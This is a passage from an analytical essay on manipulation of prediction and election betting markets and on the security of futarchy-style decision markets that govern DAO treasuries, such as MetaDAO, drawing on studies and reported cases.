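A simulation like this lets researchers see what follows from its assumptions and change them one at a time, but it cannot show that people behave as the model assumes. Smart and colleagues note that the errors in their simulated prices are about as large as the gaps between prices on Polymarket, a large betting exchange, and election forecasts by *The Economist*. But many other models could produce errors of that size.

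The simulation and Deck and colleagues' experiment also differ in who makes money. In the simulation, well-informed traders profit from the whale, while in the laboratory the manipulators usually profited at the traders' expense. The simulated traders get a new and fairly accurate reading of the truth in every round, and they don't account for the possibility that the whale knows something they don't. Each human trader had one weak clue and faced a manipulator who knew the answer.

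## Price manipulation in political betting and public markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know the correct price, but they can measure how long a price change lasts when someone causes it for reasons unrelated to the event. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) did this for three American election markets and concluded that manipulating them for more than a short time is difficult and expensive. A later experiment on hundreds of smaller markets found price changes that were still visible after two months.

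### Party money in New York

Between 1880 and 1944, New York had a large and fairly open market in election bets. At its peak in 1916, people bet about $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet publicly on their own candidates, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a fund for these bets.

Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 odds from newspapers and found 46 occasions on which someone publicly accused a party's supporters of faking the odds. In 19 cases, the accusers said bettors had spent real money to move the odds. The other 27 involved bluffs, which were offers the bettor withdrew as soon as someone accepted, or wash bets, which confederates made with each other at invented odds. The bluffs and wash bets had little effect on prices.

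Spending real money seems to have worked better. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about two cents on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. The price rose by about 12 cents over two days around an alleged Democratic attack, and about two thirds of that rise had disappeared by the fifth day. When Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, the Democrat's price was still about five cents higher five days after the alleged attack.

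They conclude that the attacks did not cause large, irreversible price changes. But half of the alleged attacks came within four days of the election, so a change that lasted five days could easily have persisted until the vote. On the other hand, some of the price changes may have been responses to real news, and the accusations may have come from people who disliked the new odds.

### Two attacks on TradeSports

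In 2004, TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin, ran a market on whether George W. Bush would be re-elected. Large sales drove the price down sharply twice that autumn.

| | September 13 | October 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the attack | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Fall in the price, per dollar of payout | 12.8 cents | 44 cents |
| Value of shares traded | $40,247 | $21,000 |
| Time after the attack until the fall was no longer statistically significant | About 45 minutes | About 3 minutes |

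TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had caused the October fall. Some commentators suspected a plot to help John Kerry, Bush's opponent, but the trading records that Rhode and Strumpf obtained did not identify anyone.

If the October seller had bought the shares back immediately, he would have lost at least $2,700. If he made all the sales himself and kept his position until Bush won, he lost about $23,000. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Time* reported on the episode. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack may have succeeded if he wanted publicity, since a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* cost $200,000.

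### Random trades in Iowa

In both of these cases, Rhode and Strumpf had to guess why people traded. To avoid this, one of them made his own uninformed trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. He traded in 11 rounds, about ten days apart, for a total of $3,116, or about 2% of all trading in these markets. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party he backed. He traded in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the false prices a better chance of lasting.

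Iowa ran two linked markets, one on who would get the most votes and another on each party's vote share. Good news for a candidate should usually raise both prices, so a trader with inside information would probably buy in both markets. The experimenter traded in only one market in seven rounds and in both markets in four rounds.

On average, the attacked price rose by 4% in the first half hour. Half of the increase was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. When he attacked only one market, the price in the other hardly moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake his trades for news. When he attacked both, prices rose by about 2% and stayed there for about twelve hours, and the effect took a day to disappear. Traders may have found a coordinated attack more convincing, but there were only four rounds.

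The price effects of attacks late in the campaign also took about a day to fade, even though the markets were larger by then. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the newer traders may have been less experienced.

They observe that recovery times seem to have shortened from days in New York to hours in Iowa and minutes on TradeSports. However, the three markets also differed in attack size and in how often prices were available. Eleven rounds in two markets are too few to detect a small lasting effect. If an attack left a price one cent too high a week later, ordinary price movements during a presidential campaign would hide it.

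### Small pushes on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem by using many more markets. They ran their experiment on Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that other users write. At the time, users could turn their winnings into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar.

Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 markets with at least ten traders each. They bought in a random third of them until the price rose by five cents, pushed the price down by five cents in another third, and left the rest alone. This created a ten-cent gap between the average prices in the two manipulated groups, after allowing for any initial differences. If traders had fully corrected the false prices, the gap would have closed.

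| Time since the trade | Remaining gap | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 cents | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 cents | 31% |
| 60 days, unsettled markets only | 5.9 cents | 41% |

The standard error of the last estimate is only about 1.1 cents, so the effect was very unlikely to be chance.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The next table shows how much of the gap had closed after a week. In every row except the first, markets are split at the median.

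| Feature of the market | Recovery where present or high | Recovery where absent or low | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Total past trading | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Metaculus is a separate forecasting site whose estimates Manifold traders can compare with the market price. All the differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi expected, but only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. They did not assign these features at random, so a market with more traders may have recovered faster for another reason, such as having an easier question.

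Their model explains why a price might never fully recover. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, and before the attack each has bet as much as she wants at the current price. After someone buys many contracts, the others will bet more against the event only if the price stays high enough to justify the extra risk. The price therefore settles between its old level and the manipulated one. In a simulation with 11 traders with a wide range of opinions, only about 40% of a five-cent price increase disappeared, even though nobody changed their mind about the event.

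Recovery is even weaker if traders learn from the price. Suppose a trader's own estimate is π, the price is p, and she adopts the estimate

λp + (1 − λ)π

When λ is zero, a trader ignores the price, and when it is one, she believes whatever the price implies. In the simulation where λ was one, traders corrected none of the manipulation. Metaculus may have helped because traders who could check its forecast had less reason to rely on Manifold's price.

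Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars, this time moving each price by four cents at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders again corrected part of the change, but prices stayed higher on average in the markets the researchers had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. The researchers followed these markets for only about a week.

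The main experiment favoured manipulation in one respect by excluding markets where a five-cent push would have cost more than about $2. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effects of their trades also lasted because a five-cent change is believable. A 44-cent fall in a few minutes, with no news about Bush, is an obvious opportunity for anyone watching. But the Iowa trades also moved prices by only a few cents, and their effects faded within a day. Iowa's presidential markets had about a thousand active traders, plenty of polls and two prices to compare, while the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders.

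### The Romney trader

A trader who keeps spending can hold up a price even in a busy market. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied all of the nearly 300,000 trades that 6,300 anonymous accounts made in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election. One account, labeled Trader B, bought contracts on Mitt Romney and sold contracts on Barack Obama, never the reverse. It put up about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks. When Obama won, it lost $6.88 million. In the blog post *The Romney Whale*, Sethi (2013) estimated the loss on bets from the final two weeks alone at close to $4 million.

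For the last few months of the campaign, Obama contracts were between five and ten cents cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair, a larger British exchange. Anyone could in principle have bought them on Intrade and sold them on Betfair for an almost certain profit, but the trade required large deposits on both exchanges and dealing in two currencies, and Betfair charged a commission on winnings.

The trader's method became visible on Election Day. By mid-afternoon, Intrade had offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents per dollar of payout, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71 cents. Obama's price on Intrade could not rise above 71 cents until someone had bought all the contracts on offer. As results came in, his price rose on Betfair but barely moved on Intrade for hours.

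Rothschild and Sethi confirmed from the trading records that most of these orders came from Trader B, who spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the price. Clearing these orders at 7:30 p.m. would have taken over $100,000, and traders had no quick way to send money to the exchange. Trader B withdrew at about 9 p.m., as voting ended in Colorado, and Obama's price immediately jumped to the Betfair level. He returned about an hour later to support Romney at a much lower price, and the gap with Betfair reopened.

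These trades clearly affected the price, but his motive is unclear. He may simply have believed that Romney would win. Rothschild and Sethi object that he could have bought Romney contracts more cheaply on Betfair, but concede that an American would have found it hard to trade there. Betting in only one direction isn't suspicious in itself, since 87% of the traders in the two main contracts did the same. Another trader risked $2.1 million, mostly on Obama, and made $867,000, but nobody has accused that trader of manipulation.

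He may also have been insuring himself against losses elsewhere. In 2004, share prices rose and fell with Bush's chances, so an investor who expected to lose money if a Republican won could have offset the risk by betting on the Republican. But when Obama's price fell from 71 to about 65 cents after a poor first debate in 2012, S&P 500 futures fell slightly instead of rising. A bet on Romney would therefore have been poor insurance for a bet against the stock market as a whole, although Rothschild and Sethi cannot rule out that he was protecting a more specific investment.

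The remaining explanation is political. A supporter might have wanted to keep donors and volunteers from giving up, and $6.88 million is small next to the $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race. Rothschild and Sethi consider this the more plausible explanation. I think the Election Day orders are the best evidence for it, because someone who only wants to profit has little reason to keep offering the same price while news is making that price worse for him. However, a trader who was stubbornly confident would have made the same trades.

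### The French trader

A similar dispute arose in 2024 over Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange. A French trader who called himself Théo used several accounts to bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump. In October, Polymarket's price for Trump was well above most statistical forecasts, and some commentators suspected that the bets were meant to make a Trump victory look inevitable.

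Théo told *The Wall Street Journal* that he only wanted to make money. He said he had paid for private polls that asked people whom they expected their neighbours to vote for, because he thought Trump's supporters were reluctant to admit their own preference. If his account is true, he did what prediction markets are supposed to reward by paying for information that others lacked and moving the price toward it. Trump won, and Théo made tens of millions of dollars from the bets.

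The profit makes this account more believable but does not prove it, because a propagandist who backed Trump would have made just as much. Likewise, Trader B's loss does not prove that he was a manipulator. One election provides very little evidence about whether a price of 60 or 65 cents was right. How a trader bought would be better evidence of his motive. Someone with private information wants to buy as cheaply as possible, so he has a reason to hide his orders and look for the lowest price on any exchange. Someone who wants the public to see a high price has a reason to buy openly and push the price up. Even this evidence would not be conclusive, because a very large honest bet also moves the price, and a trader can have good information and still want his candidate to win.

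### Reading a price jump

A quick reversal in price does not show that someone manipulated it, because prices can also jump and fall back after real and important news. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) collects figures from Tsang and Yang's study of Polymarket transactions that include an example from 2024. Trump's price rose by 11.1 cents after his June debate with Joe Biden, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting level. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, it rose by 10.9 cents and was still that much higher four hours later.

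Nechepurenko proposes an index to identify the price changes that people are most likely to act on. It gives a higher score when a change persists, when most traders are on the same side, and when many traders contribute to it. The debate scores about 0.15 and the assassination attempt about 0.68. These are rough estimates because he lacked data on how concentrated the trading was and assumed a moderate level for every event. A manipulator also produces one-sided trading, as he acknowledges, so without good data on concentration the index could give a successful attack a high score.

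A market's size is not a reliable guide either. Polymarket handled about $7 billion of trades in 2024, and as its presidential market grew, the effect of a given order on the price fell by more than a factor of ten, which makes manipulation more expensive. Yet Nechepurenko cites a comparison by Clinton and Huang in which the most visible exchange, with the deepest trading, was the least accurate of those studied. Wash trades, the electronic equivalent of New York's wash bets, can also inflate trading volume without adding anyone who would correct a false price. Rasooly and Rozzi found that busier markets recover faster, but this is reassuring only if the trading is real.

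Polymarket records every trade publicly, but few people look at the records. In *Prediction Laundering*, Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) interviewed 27 people as they explored the site. They argue that the general public sees a percentage that looks like a consensus and hides the influence of large traders, while people with technical skills can examine the trades behind it.

### Whether anyone acts on the price

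A false election price has effects outside the market only if people respond to it, and politicians have long believed that they do. In 1916, Democrats complained that Republicans were betting on Wall Street to lengthen the odds on Woodrow Wilson and influence farmers in upstate New York, who had supposedly followed the betting in earlier elections.

The evidence is clearest for journalists, because newspapers reported the New York odds almost daily and covered the attack on TradeSports. An arbitrageur whom PBS interviewed about Trader B said that Intrade's predictions had themselves become news.

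The evidence on donors comes mainly from polls in primary elections. Rothschild and Sethi describe research by Diana Mutz, which distinguishes donors who give when their candidate is slipping from those who give only when he looks likely to win. A higher price might attract money from the second group but lose some from the first, so a manipulator could not be sure of raising more overall. Nechepurenko suggests that Polymarket influenced donors and party leaders in 2024, when its price for Biden's withdrawal rose from about 19% before the debate to 50% the next day. But the donors and party leaders had all seen the debate too, and he does not measure the price's separate effect on them.

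Voters seem to respond less. Rothschild and Sethi also describe a Dutch experiment with more than 23,000 people, in which a party's level in the polls had no significant effect on how people intended to vote. Presenting the same polls in a way that suggested the party was gaining support increased the number of people who intended to vote for it. If betting prices work the same way, a manipulator would gain more from visibly raising a price than from holding it steady, as Trader B did on Election Day. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that he achieved any political goal, because anyone could compare Intrade with Betfair and people were already discussing possible manipulation online.

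### When the price makes the choice

No decision depended on any of these prices. Trader B spent $6.88 million for, at most, an indirect and uncertain influence on an election. If a price determines who becomes chief executive or whether a budget is approved, a trader who controls that price until the deadline gets the decision she wants, even if nobody believes the price is accurate. She may therefore be willing to spend much more relative to the size of the market.

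A manipulator in a decision market may also need to spend less. All bets in the New York, TradeSports, Iowa and Intrade markets stood, so creating false prices cost money, while the max rule can refund a manipulator's false bets. The closest real example is an experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them before the race. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But Camerer's cancellations took his money out of the pool before the odds became final, whereas a decision market refunds the manipulator only after the price has influenced the decision.

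Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment resembles manipulation of a decision market with two options. A trader who wants one option chosen can push its price up by five cents and the other's down by five. If the prices then behaved like those on Manifold, 7.5 cents of this ten-cent shift would remain after a week. That would overturn any smaller lead, even if one price had to stay ahead for most of a week, as Hanson suggests. A company's decision market is also likely to have few traders and no outside forecast, like the Manifold markets that recovered most slowly.

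An important decision would attract more attention than a typical question on Manifold, and an active market can correct an obvious error quickly, as happened on TradeSports. But traders need a potential profit and available money to correct an error, and the refund rule often removes the profit. On Election Day in 2012, traders could see that Intrade's price was out of line with Betfair's but could not get funds to Intrade in time. A sponsor can reduce this funding problem by accepting deposits well before the deadline and keeping the market open long enough for new money to arrive.

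## Markets that govern real treasuries

Since November 2023, decision markets have controlled real money at a small number of cryptocurrency organisations called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A program on a blockchain holds each DAO's treasury and can pay out money without anyone's signature, so it can act on a market's result automatically. People own tokens in the DAO, and these trade at a market price, much as shares do.

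Most DAOs make decisions by voting, usually with one vote per token. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) published an early proposal to use markets instead, so that analysts could earn money by studying a decision and trading on what they found. MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, was the first to use decision markets at scale. It governs itself with them and runs them for other organisations.

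The sums these markets govern are still modest. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* put the total in October 2026 at $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, or about $2.3 million each. MetaDAO's documentation lists 96 proposals from only 14 organisations. Galaxy's count may be higher because it includes DAOs on rival platforms, or some that have not yet held a decision. Galaxy also has an interest in these markets, since MetaDAO has agreed to lend it up to 600,000 tokens to trade as a market maker.

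### Pass and fail tokens

Suppose a DAO's token trades at $1 and someone proposes spending treasury money on a new app. As MetaDAO explains in an early guide for traders, the program opens two markets in the token, one in case the proposal passes and one in case it fails. A trader receives one "pass dollar" and one "fail dollar" for each digital dollar deposited.

If a trader deposits $102, she gets 102 pass dollars and 102 fail dollars. She can spend the pass dollars on 100 pass tokens at $1.02 each and keep the fail dollars. If the proposal passes, the pass tokens turn into 100 ordinary tokens and the fail dollars become worthless. If it fails, the pass tokens become worthless and the fail dollars turn back into $102, so she gets her refund without anyone reversing a trade.

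Someone who already owns tokens can split them in the same way. If he sells his pass tokens for pass dollars, he cashes out of the organisation if the proposal passes and keeps his tokens if it fails.

OldTek's contracts paid out according to the share price a year later. In MetaDAO's markets, a successful buyer owns the token itself, and its price serves as the welfare measure. When trading ends, the program compares the average prices in the two markets. MetaDAO originally allowed five days for trading and required the pass price to be more than 5% above the fail price.

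According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*, the current rules allow three days of trading. For a proposal from outside the project's team to pass, the pass price must be 3% above the fail price. A proposal from the team passes unless the pass price is more than 3% below the fail price. Anyone can submit a proposal if enough tokens are staked on it, by default between 200,000 and 1.5 million, but stakers can withdraw their tokens afterwards without penalty. If a proposal passes, the program carries out the payment or other change written into the proposal.

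### How much the average protects

Averaging makes it hard to win with a late trade like the studio owner's. To raise a three-day average by 3% in the last hour, a trader would have to hold the price 216% above its normal level for the whole hour. Another rule limits how fast the price used in the average can change. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* puts the usual limit at 1% to 5% of the token's price per minute. With a 1% limit, a price that triples for one minute counts as only 1% higher.

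But Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* points out that an average gives the first day as much weight as the last, although most traders pay attention only near the end. Someone who holds the price 9% too high on the first day raises the three-day average by 3%.

Flaws in the program can also produce the wrong result. Reith and Slusallek (2024), in *Security Peer Review*, audited MetaDAO's code and found that the average price kept updating after the deadline until somebody closed the proposal, so a large price move in between could reverse the result. MetaDAO accepted this risk at the time. The auditors also found that one proposal could contain an instruction to settle another proposal's markets regardless of their prices, a fault that MetaDAO fixed.

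The hurdle does little on its own. Blockworks' *Token Transparency MetaDAO*, a disclosure that MetaDAO wrote itself, lists 299,116 tokens and $925,178 in its main trading pool, which implies a price of about $3.09. The project moves half of the pool into the conditional markets while a proposal is live. Reith and Slusallek describe the market maker as one that keeps the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars constant. With D dollars on its side of the market, raising the price by 3% then takes

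D × (√1.03 − 1)

When D is $462,589, this is about $6,900. If the token is worth $3.09 whether or not the proposal passes, the buyer overpays by only about $100. This rough calculation leaves out fees and assumes nobody else trades. The real protection is that other people can sell to her at the inflated price, and she has to keep buying for three days.

Stealing from a treasury is harder in a decision market than in a token vote. In the summer of 2026, a single address used a vote to take more than $21 million from the treasury of BONK, a joke currency. According to Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*, the thief acquired about $8 million worth of tokens, some of them borrowed, and only six other voters took part. Opponents earned nothing by voting against the proposal. In a decision market, they could have sold their tokens to the thief at a high price, and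 the sale would have stood if the theft went through.

### Proposals that someone paid to pass

MetaDAO's sixth proposal would have sold a large block of treasury tokens to Ben Hawkins for much less than the market price. MetaDAO reports that he put about $250,000 of his own money into trying to get it passed, and that the market rejected it anyway. He probably lost much less than that, because buyers of pass tokens get all their money back when a proposal fails. He could lose money only on trades in the fail market, such as selling tokens there for less than they were worth. MetaDAO's account appears in a document aimed at potential customers and gives no prices.

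Umbra, a privacy project, raised its money through MetaDAO and let decision markets control its treasury. On July 31, 2026, an attacker tried to steal $1.57 million, nearly everything Umbra had, by submitting a proposal to send it to the attacker's own wallet. The market rejected the proposal, as Blockworks' *The Market Said No* reported. According to Solana Compass, the news site Crypto Briefing thought the margin of safety was not enormous.

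Such a crude proposal should be the easiest kind to defeat. If a theft would cut a token's value from $1 to $0.10, almost every holder will want to sell at $1.03. Unless the attacker buys nearly all the tokens, the price will fall and the proposal will fail.

A discounted sale to investors is less obviously harmful. In October 2025, MetaDAO's team proposed creating about 1.47 million new tokens and selling them for $6 million to two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* puts the price of $4.08 per token at 30% to 40% below the market, so the two firms stood to gain between $2.6 million and $4 million on paper.

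The new tokens would have diluted existing holders by 7% or 8%. Because the treasury would also have received $6 million, the direct loss to each holder would have been smaller, between 2% and 3% of the token's value. Traders could still have favoured the sale if they expected the money or the investors' help to be worth more than this loss. After about $879,000 of trading, the market rejected the sale.

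The token's price rose by more than 16% that day, to over $6.95. The rise was too large to come only from avoiding dilution, and The Defiant attributes part of it to the success of Umbra's fundraising. Later sales are better evidence that the rejection helped holders. MetaDAO's disclosure lists $10 million in sales to Variant and three other investors, and about 1.3 million tokens sold after the token was split in 2025. If these are the same sales, the average price was about $7.70. The episode shows that a market can reject a deal the project's own team wants, but because The Defiant does not say who traded on either side, it does not show that a market can defeat a determined manipulator.

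In June 2026, a market approved a plan to take a project called Zinc private by paying holders 15 cents per token and winding up the token project. Solana Compass reported closing prices of 16.14 cents in the pass market and 15.45 cents in the fail market, after $647,450 of trading. The pass price was 4.5% higher, which was enough to meet the threshold for an outsider's proposal.

The pass price was 16.14 cents for a token that the plan would redeem for 15, so a buyer would lose about 7% unless holders were due something besides the cash. Those taking the project private had a reason to support the pass price, which could explain why it exceeded the payout. An extra payment to holders could also explain it, and the prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

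### When token holders want the cash

Token holders can also have a stake in the decision. In March 2026, holders of Ranger Finance's token proposed liquidating its treasury. They claimed that the company had misstated its 2025 revenue to attract investment and that most of its customers were short-term users chasing rewards. The market approved the proposal after three days, and the program removed $5.04 million from the treasury and trading pools to return to holders.

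Anyone who had bought the token for less than its share of the treasury's cash could profit from a liquidation, even if the business had good prospects. According to SolanaFloor's report on the dispute, supporters saw the case as proof that decision markets protect investors, while critics said poorly informed traders had produced a bad result. Ranger later shut down. SolanaFloor (2026) reported that Ranger's side blamed the liquidation for disrupting plans for staff, suppliers and growth, though losses from an attack on another platform, Drift, made matters worse.

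Ranger's founders had stayed out of an earlier market on whether to spend $2 million buying back tokens. SolanaFloor reported that they preferred to let the market run its course. This kept people with an obvious interest from influencing the price, but the market also lost the knowledge of the people who knew the company best. A rule against trading by insiders has the same two effects, as with OldTek's directors.

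Few people may be around to replace that information. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counted 10,318 trades on MetaDAO between May 2024 and early 2025, averaging $219 each. A typical decision had about 246 trades, and some of the traders may have taken part mainly in the hope of free tokens.

### Optimism's contest and company markets

A token's price can guide a decision only if the decision affects the token's value. Galaxy's *Prediction Markets' Next Frontier* argues that this rules out many existing tokens. For example, the owner of a blockchain's governance token may gain nothing when an app built on that blockchain succeeds, so the token's price is little help in deciding which apps should get grants.

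Optimism, a network connected to Ethereum, used a different measure in a contest that began in March 2025. Participants used play tokens to bet on whether deposits in particular apps would rise or fall, and those who were right were to receive Optimism's real token on June 12. The play tokens let people join without risking money, but also removed the losses that are supposed to discourage dishonest bets. A participant who wanted an app to look promising could bet on it and give up only some of their chance at a prize.

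Companies have had more experience with interested traders, because employees often bet on their own employer's projects. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. Although the markets were small and the rewards weak, their forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the companies' experts. The markets' biases, most notably optimism at Google, generally shrank over time, and more experienced traders tended to bet against them.

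This is encouraging evidence about honest enthusiasm, which is probably the most common bias in a company. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because these markets were used to forecast, not to choose which projects went ahead. An engineer who overrated his own product lost a small bet, but in a decision market the same bet might have saved his job.

Companies have been reluctant to take that further step. In *Power Futarchy*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that chief executives block it because they fear losing control over important choices, even when giving up that control would raise profits. Shareholders have not insisted on it, just as they have not stopped managers from adopting "poison pills", which are defences against takeovers that would pay shareholders well.

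Hanson therefore suggests offering managers markets that serve their own ambitions. A company would define a measure of one manager's success over the rest of her career, and traders would estimate how each of her choices would affect it. Anyone able to do her serious harm would receive a stake in her success. They could sell that stake but could not bet against her. Hanson thinks managers might adopt such markets willingly, and that better-informed office politics might do less damage than the present kind. The proposal is speculative, and it gives up the aim of choosing what is best for the company.

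### Getting paid without doing the work

Proposals that look normal are harder for token futarchy to handle. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes five ways a proposer could get an unjustified payment approved. All five are hypothetical examples with invented numbers. They assume that a proposal passes only if the pass price is at least 2% above the fail price.

In one example, a proposer asks a DAO for $300,000 to arrange a partnership with a digital wallet maker. The partnership would be worth having, but delivering it would cost her $180,000, and her contract lets her decide whether to do so. She offers to buy any number of pass tokens at $1.02, while fail tokens trade at $1. If the proposal passes and she doesn't do the work, each token will be worth 99 cents, so she will lose three cents on every one she buys.

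| Tokens that others sell to her | Loss on the tokens if she does no work | Cost of doing the work | What she does | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | $120,000 | $180,000 | Nothing | $180,000 |
| 10 million | $300,000 | $180,000 | Delivers the partnership | $120,000 |

In the second row, the completed work makes the tokens worth the $1.02 she paid, so the work is all she gives up. She never has to do the work and also lose money on the tokens. If the proposal fails, she gets her money back and loses only the cost of submitting it.

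She changes her mind once total sales reach 6 million tokens, which is $180,000 divided by three cents. This discourages the people who ought to oppose her. Someone who sells a token at $1.02 makes three cents if she does no work, but nothing if total sales go above 6 million and she delivers. If delivery made the token worth more than $1.02, he would lose money. Sellers therefore have a reason to stop just short of the amount that would make her deliver.

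Suing her would not help, because she kept to the contract. Somebody has to notice the clause and reject the proposal before trading starts.

### A million dollars for the proposer

In the other main example, a proposer asks the DAO to pay her own consulting company $1 million for routine work it doesn't need. Traders think the token would be worth 98 cents if the payment goes through and $1 if it doesn't. To get the proposal approved, she has to hold the pass price at $1.02, so she overpays by four cents per token. If people sell her 10 million tokens, she loses $400,000 on them and receives $1 million, for a profit of $600,000. She would break even if holders sold her 25 million tokens.

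Many holders who dislike the proposal will not sell in the pass market, where selling means giving up their tokens for cash if the proposal passes. A holder who expects the token to be worth $1.50 in a few years may think the payment is a waste and still refuse $1.02. The proposer does not need to persuade such holders as long as they don't sell.

The example leaves open how many tokens exist, but the same reasoning gives a general rule. Let d be the payment as a fraction of the organisation's total value and h the hurdle. The proposer overpays by about h + d for each dollar's worth of tokens, so the attack stops being profitable when holders sell her this share of all tokens:

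d / (h + d)

| Payment as a share of the organisation's value | Share that must be sold with a 2% hurdle | Share that must be sold with a 10% hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 5% |
| 2% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 83% | 50% |

This rough calculation assumes the payment is the only harm. A higher hurdle makes the attack much more expensive, but a 10% hurdle would also block every honest proposal that adds less than 10% to the token's value.

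The proposer also has to put up $10.2 million to buy 10 million tokens at $1.02 each, for a profit of $600,000, and she may struggle to sell the tokens afterwards. The post's figures don't account for this. The attack therefore suits a wealthy investor who already wants to own the token better than it suits an ordinary consultant.

Letting people short pass tokens (sell ones they do not own) would bring in outside opponents. They too would face risk, because the consulting work might prove valuable or the proposer might know something they don't. The danger is therefore greatest for proposals that do only slight harm, because a seller has little to gain from being right about them.

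The proposer could attack the fail market instead. A participant in the discussion of *Practical Futarchy Setup*, an earlier post on the same forum, noticed that this can be risk-free. In the consulting example, she could sell fail tokens until their price dropped to 96 cents. The pass price of 98 cents would then clear the 2% hurdle, and her sales would be void once the proposal passed.

However, as at OldTek, her opponents can profit from correcting the price of the option she opposes, but not the price of the one she supports. So if she expects strong opposition, she may prefer to overpay in the pass market.

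A discussion of *Votes as buy orders*, a related voting scheme, describes another gap, which arises when everyone is sure that a proposal will fail. Nobody then has a reason to tie up money opposing it, so a few such proposals will succeed. One suggested remedy is to charge proposers 1% of the money they ask for, which would be $10,000 in the consulting example. MetaDAO's refundable stake does not impose such a cost.

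### Uncertainty and threats

The remaining examples depend on what traders know or fear. One is the confidential deal with a trading firm described earlier, in which the proposer hides the terms and so makes sceptics afraid to bet against her.

In another, a proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign before anyone knows whether a large exchange will join it. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if the exchange joins, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 if not. The DAO would lose $280,000 on average by funding it. But the proposal is more likely to pass if the exchange joins, so traders give that case more weight when they price pass tokens. This is decision selection bias again, and the proposer created it by choosing when to submit.

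In the last example, a firm that provides trading services asks for $500,000 to continue work worth only $100,000, and threatens to withdraw and do damage if the DAO refuses. The threat lowers the fail price from $1 to 96.5 cents. The pass price now needs to be only 98.4 cents for the proposal to pass, and traders think the token is worth 99 cents if the DAO pays.

The proposal passes without any false trades, because both prices are accurate: once the threat exists, paying is better than refusing. The DAO would do better with a reputation for never paying, but it cannot build one through a program that judges each proposal separately by comparing two prices. This attack is rarer than the others because the firm needs a believable threat and must care little about its future business.

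### Whether holders would punish extraction

One reader replied that the post underestimates how sharply the price would fall. If a DAO lets someone take 2% of its value, people will expect others to try, so the token should lose much more than 2%. He cited a developer who asked Kleros, a DAO that settles disputes, for a job at above the market rate when there was no vacancy. Hiring the developer might have directly cost Kleros 1% or 2% of its value, but the reader would have priced the token 5% to 10% lower if the request were approved.

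In the consulting example, a discount of that size would leave the token worth 90 to 95 cents. The proposer would then overpay by 7 to 12 cents per token and would lose money once holders sold 8 to 14 million tokens, rather than 25 million. This makes the attack much less attractive, provided the token does fall that far after the payment.

The post's author doubts that one bad approval causes later ones, because the hurdle remains in place and traders judge each new proposal separately. An approval may also alert opponents and lead to stricter checks. The reader answered that a bad approval would still be evidence that the organisation had been weak all along, which is enough reason to pay less for the token if the proposal passes.

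The author accepts that this belief could deter an attack. But the belief is another form of selection bias, and randomising decisions to defeat the badly timed advertising proposal would weaken it too. A DAO that keeps the bias for protection therefore remains open to exploitation through it. A lower valuation also does not always lead to a sale, since a holder who would sell only at 20% above the market price may still keep the token after lowering their valuation by 10%.

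The reader's argument seems strongest for payments that everyone recognises as extraction. Traders are less likely to mark a token down by 10% over a consulting contract that might just be poor value, which is the kind of proposal an attacker would need.

### Gatekeepers in practice

The post concludes that an open and fully automatic token futarchy cannot yet be secure. Random settlement and short selling would help, but someone must still reject contracts that make delivery optional, proposals that hide important facts, and threats. Those reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's proposals. The author knows of no other defence against all five attacks but does not claim that none is possible.

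Only one of the five, the payment to the proposer, closely resembles any of MetaDAO's contested decisions. Hawkins spent money to support a transfer to himself, and Umbra's attacker asked for almost the whole treasury. Both attempts failed, and both were more blatant than the consulting contract. A less blatant attack that succeeded would be hard to recognise because it would look like an ordinary decision that turned out badly.

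According to MetaDAO's disclosure, a group of key holders can change its program and remove or cancel proposals. Any three of them can act together, and the company that develops MetaDAO's software directs the group. In the documentation, the team also reserves the right to overrule the markets in extreme cases while the system is in beta. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually.

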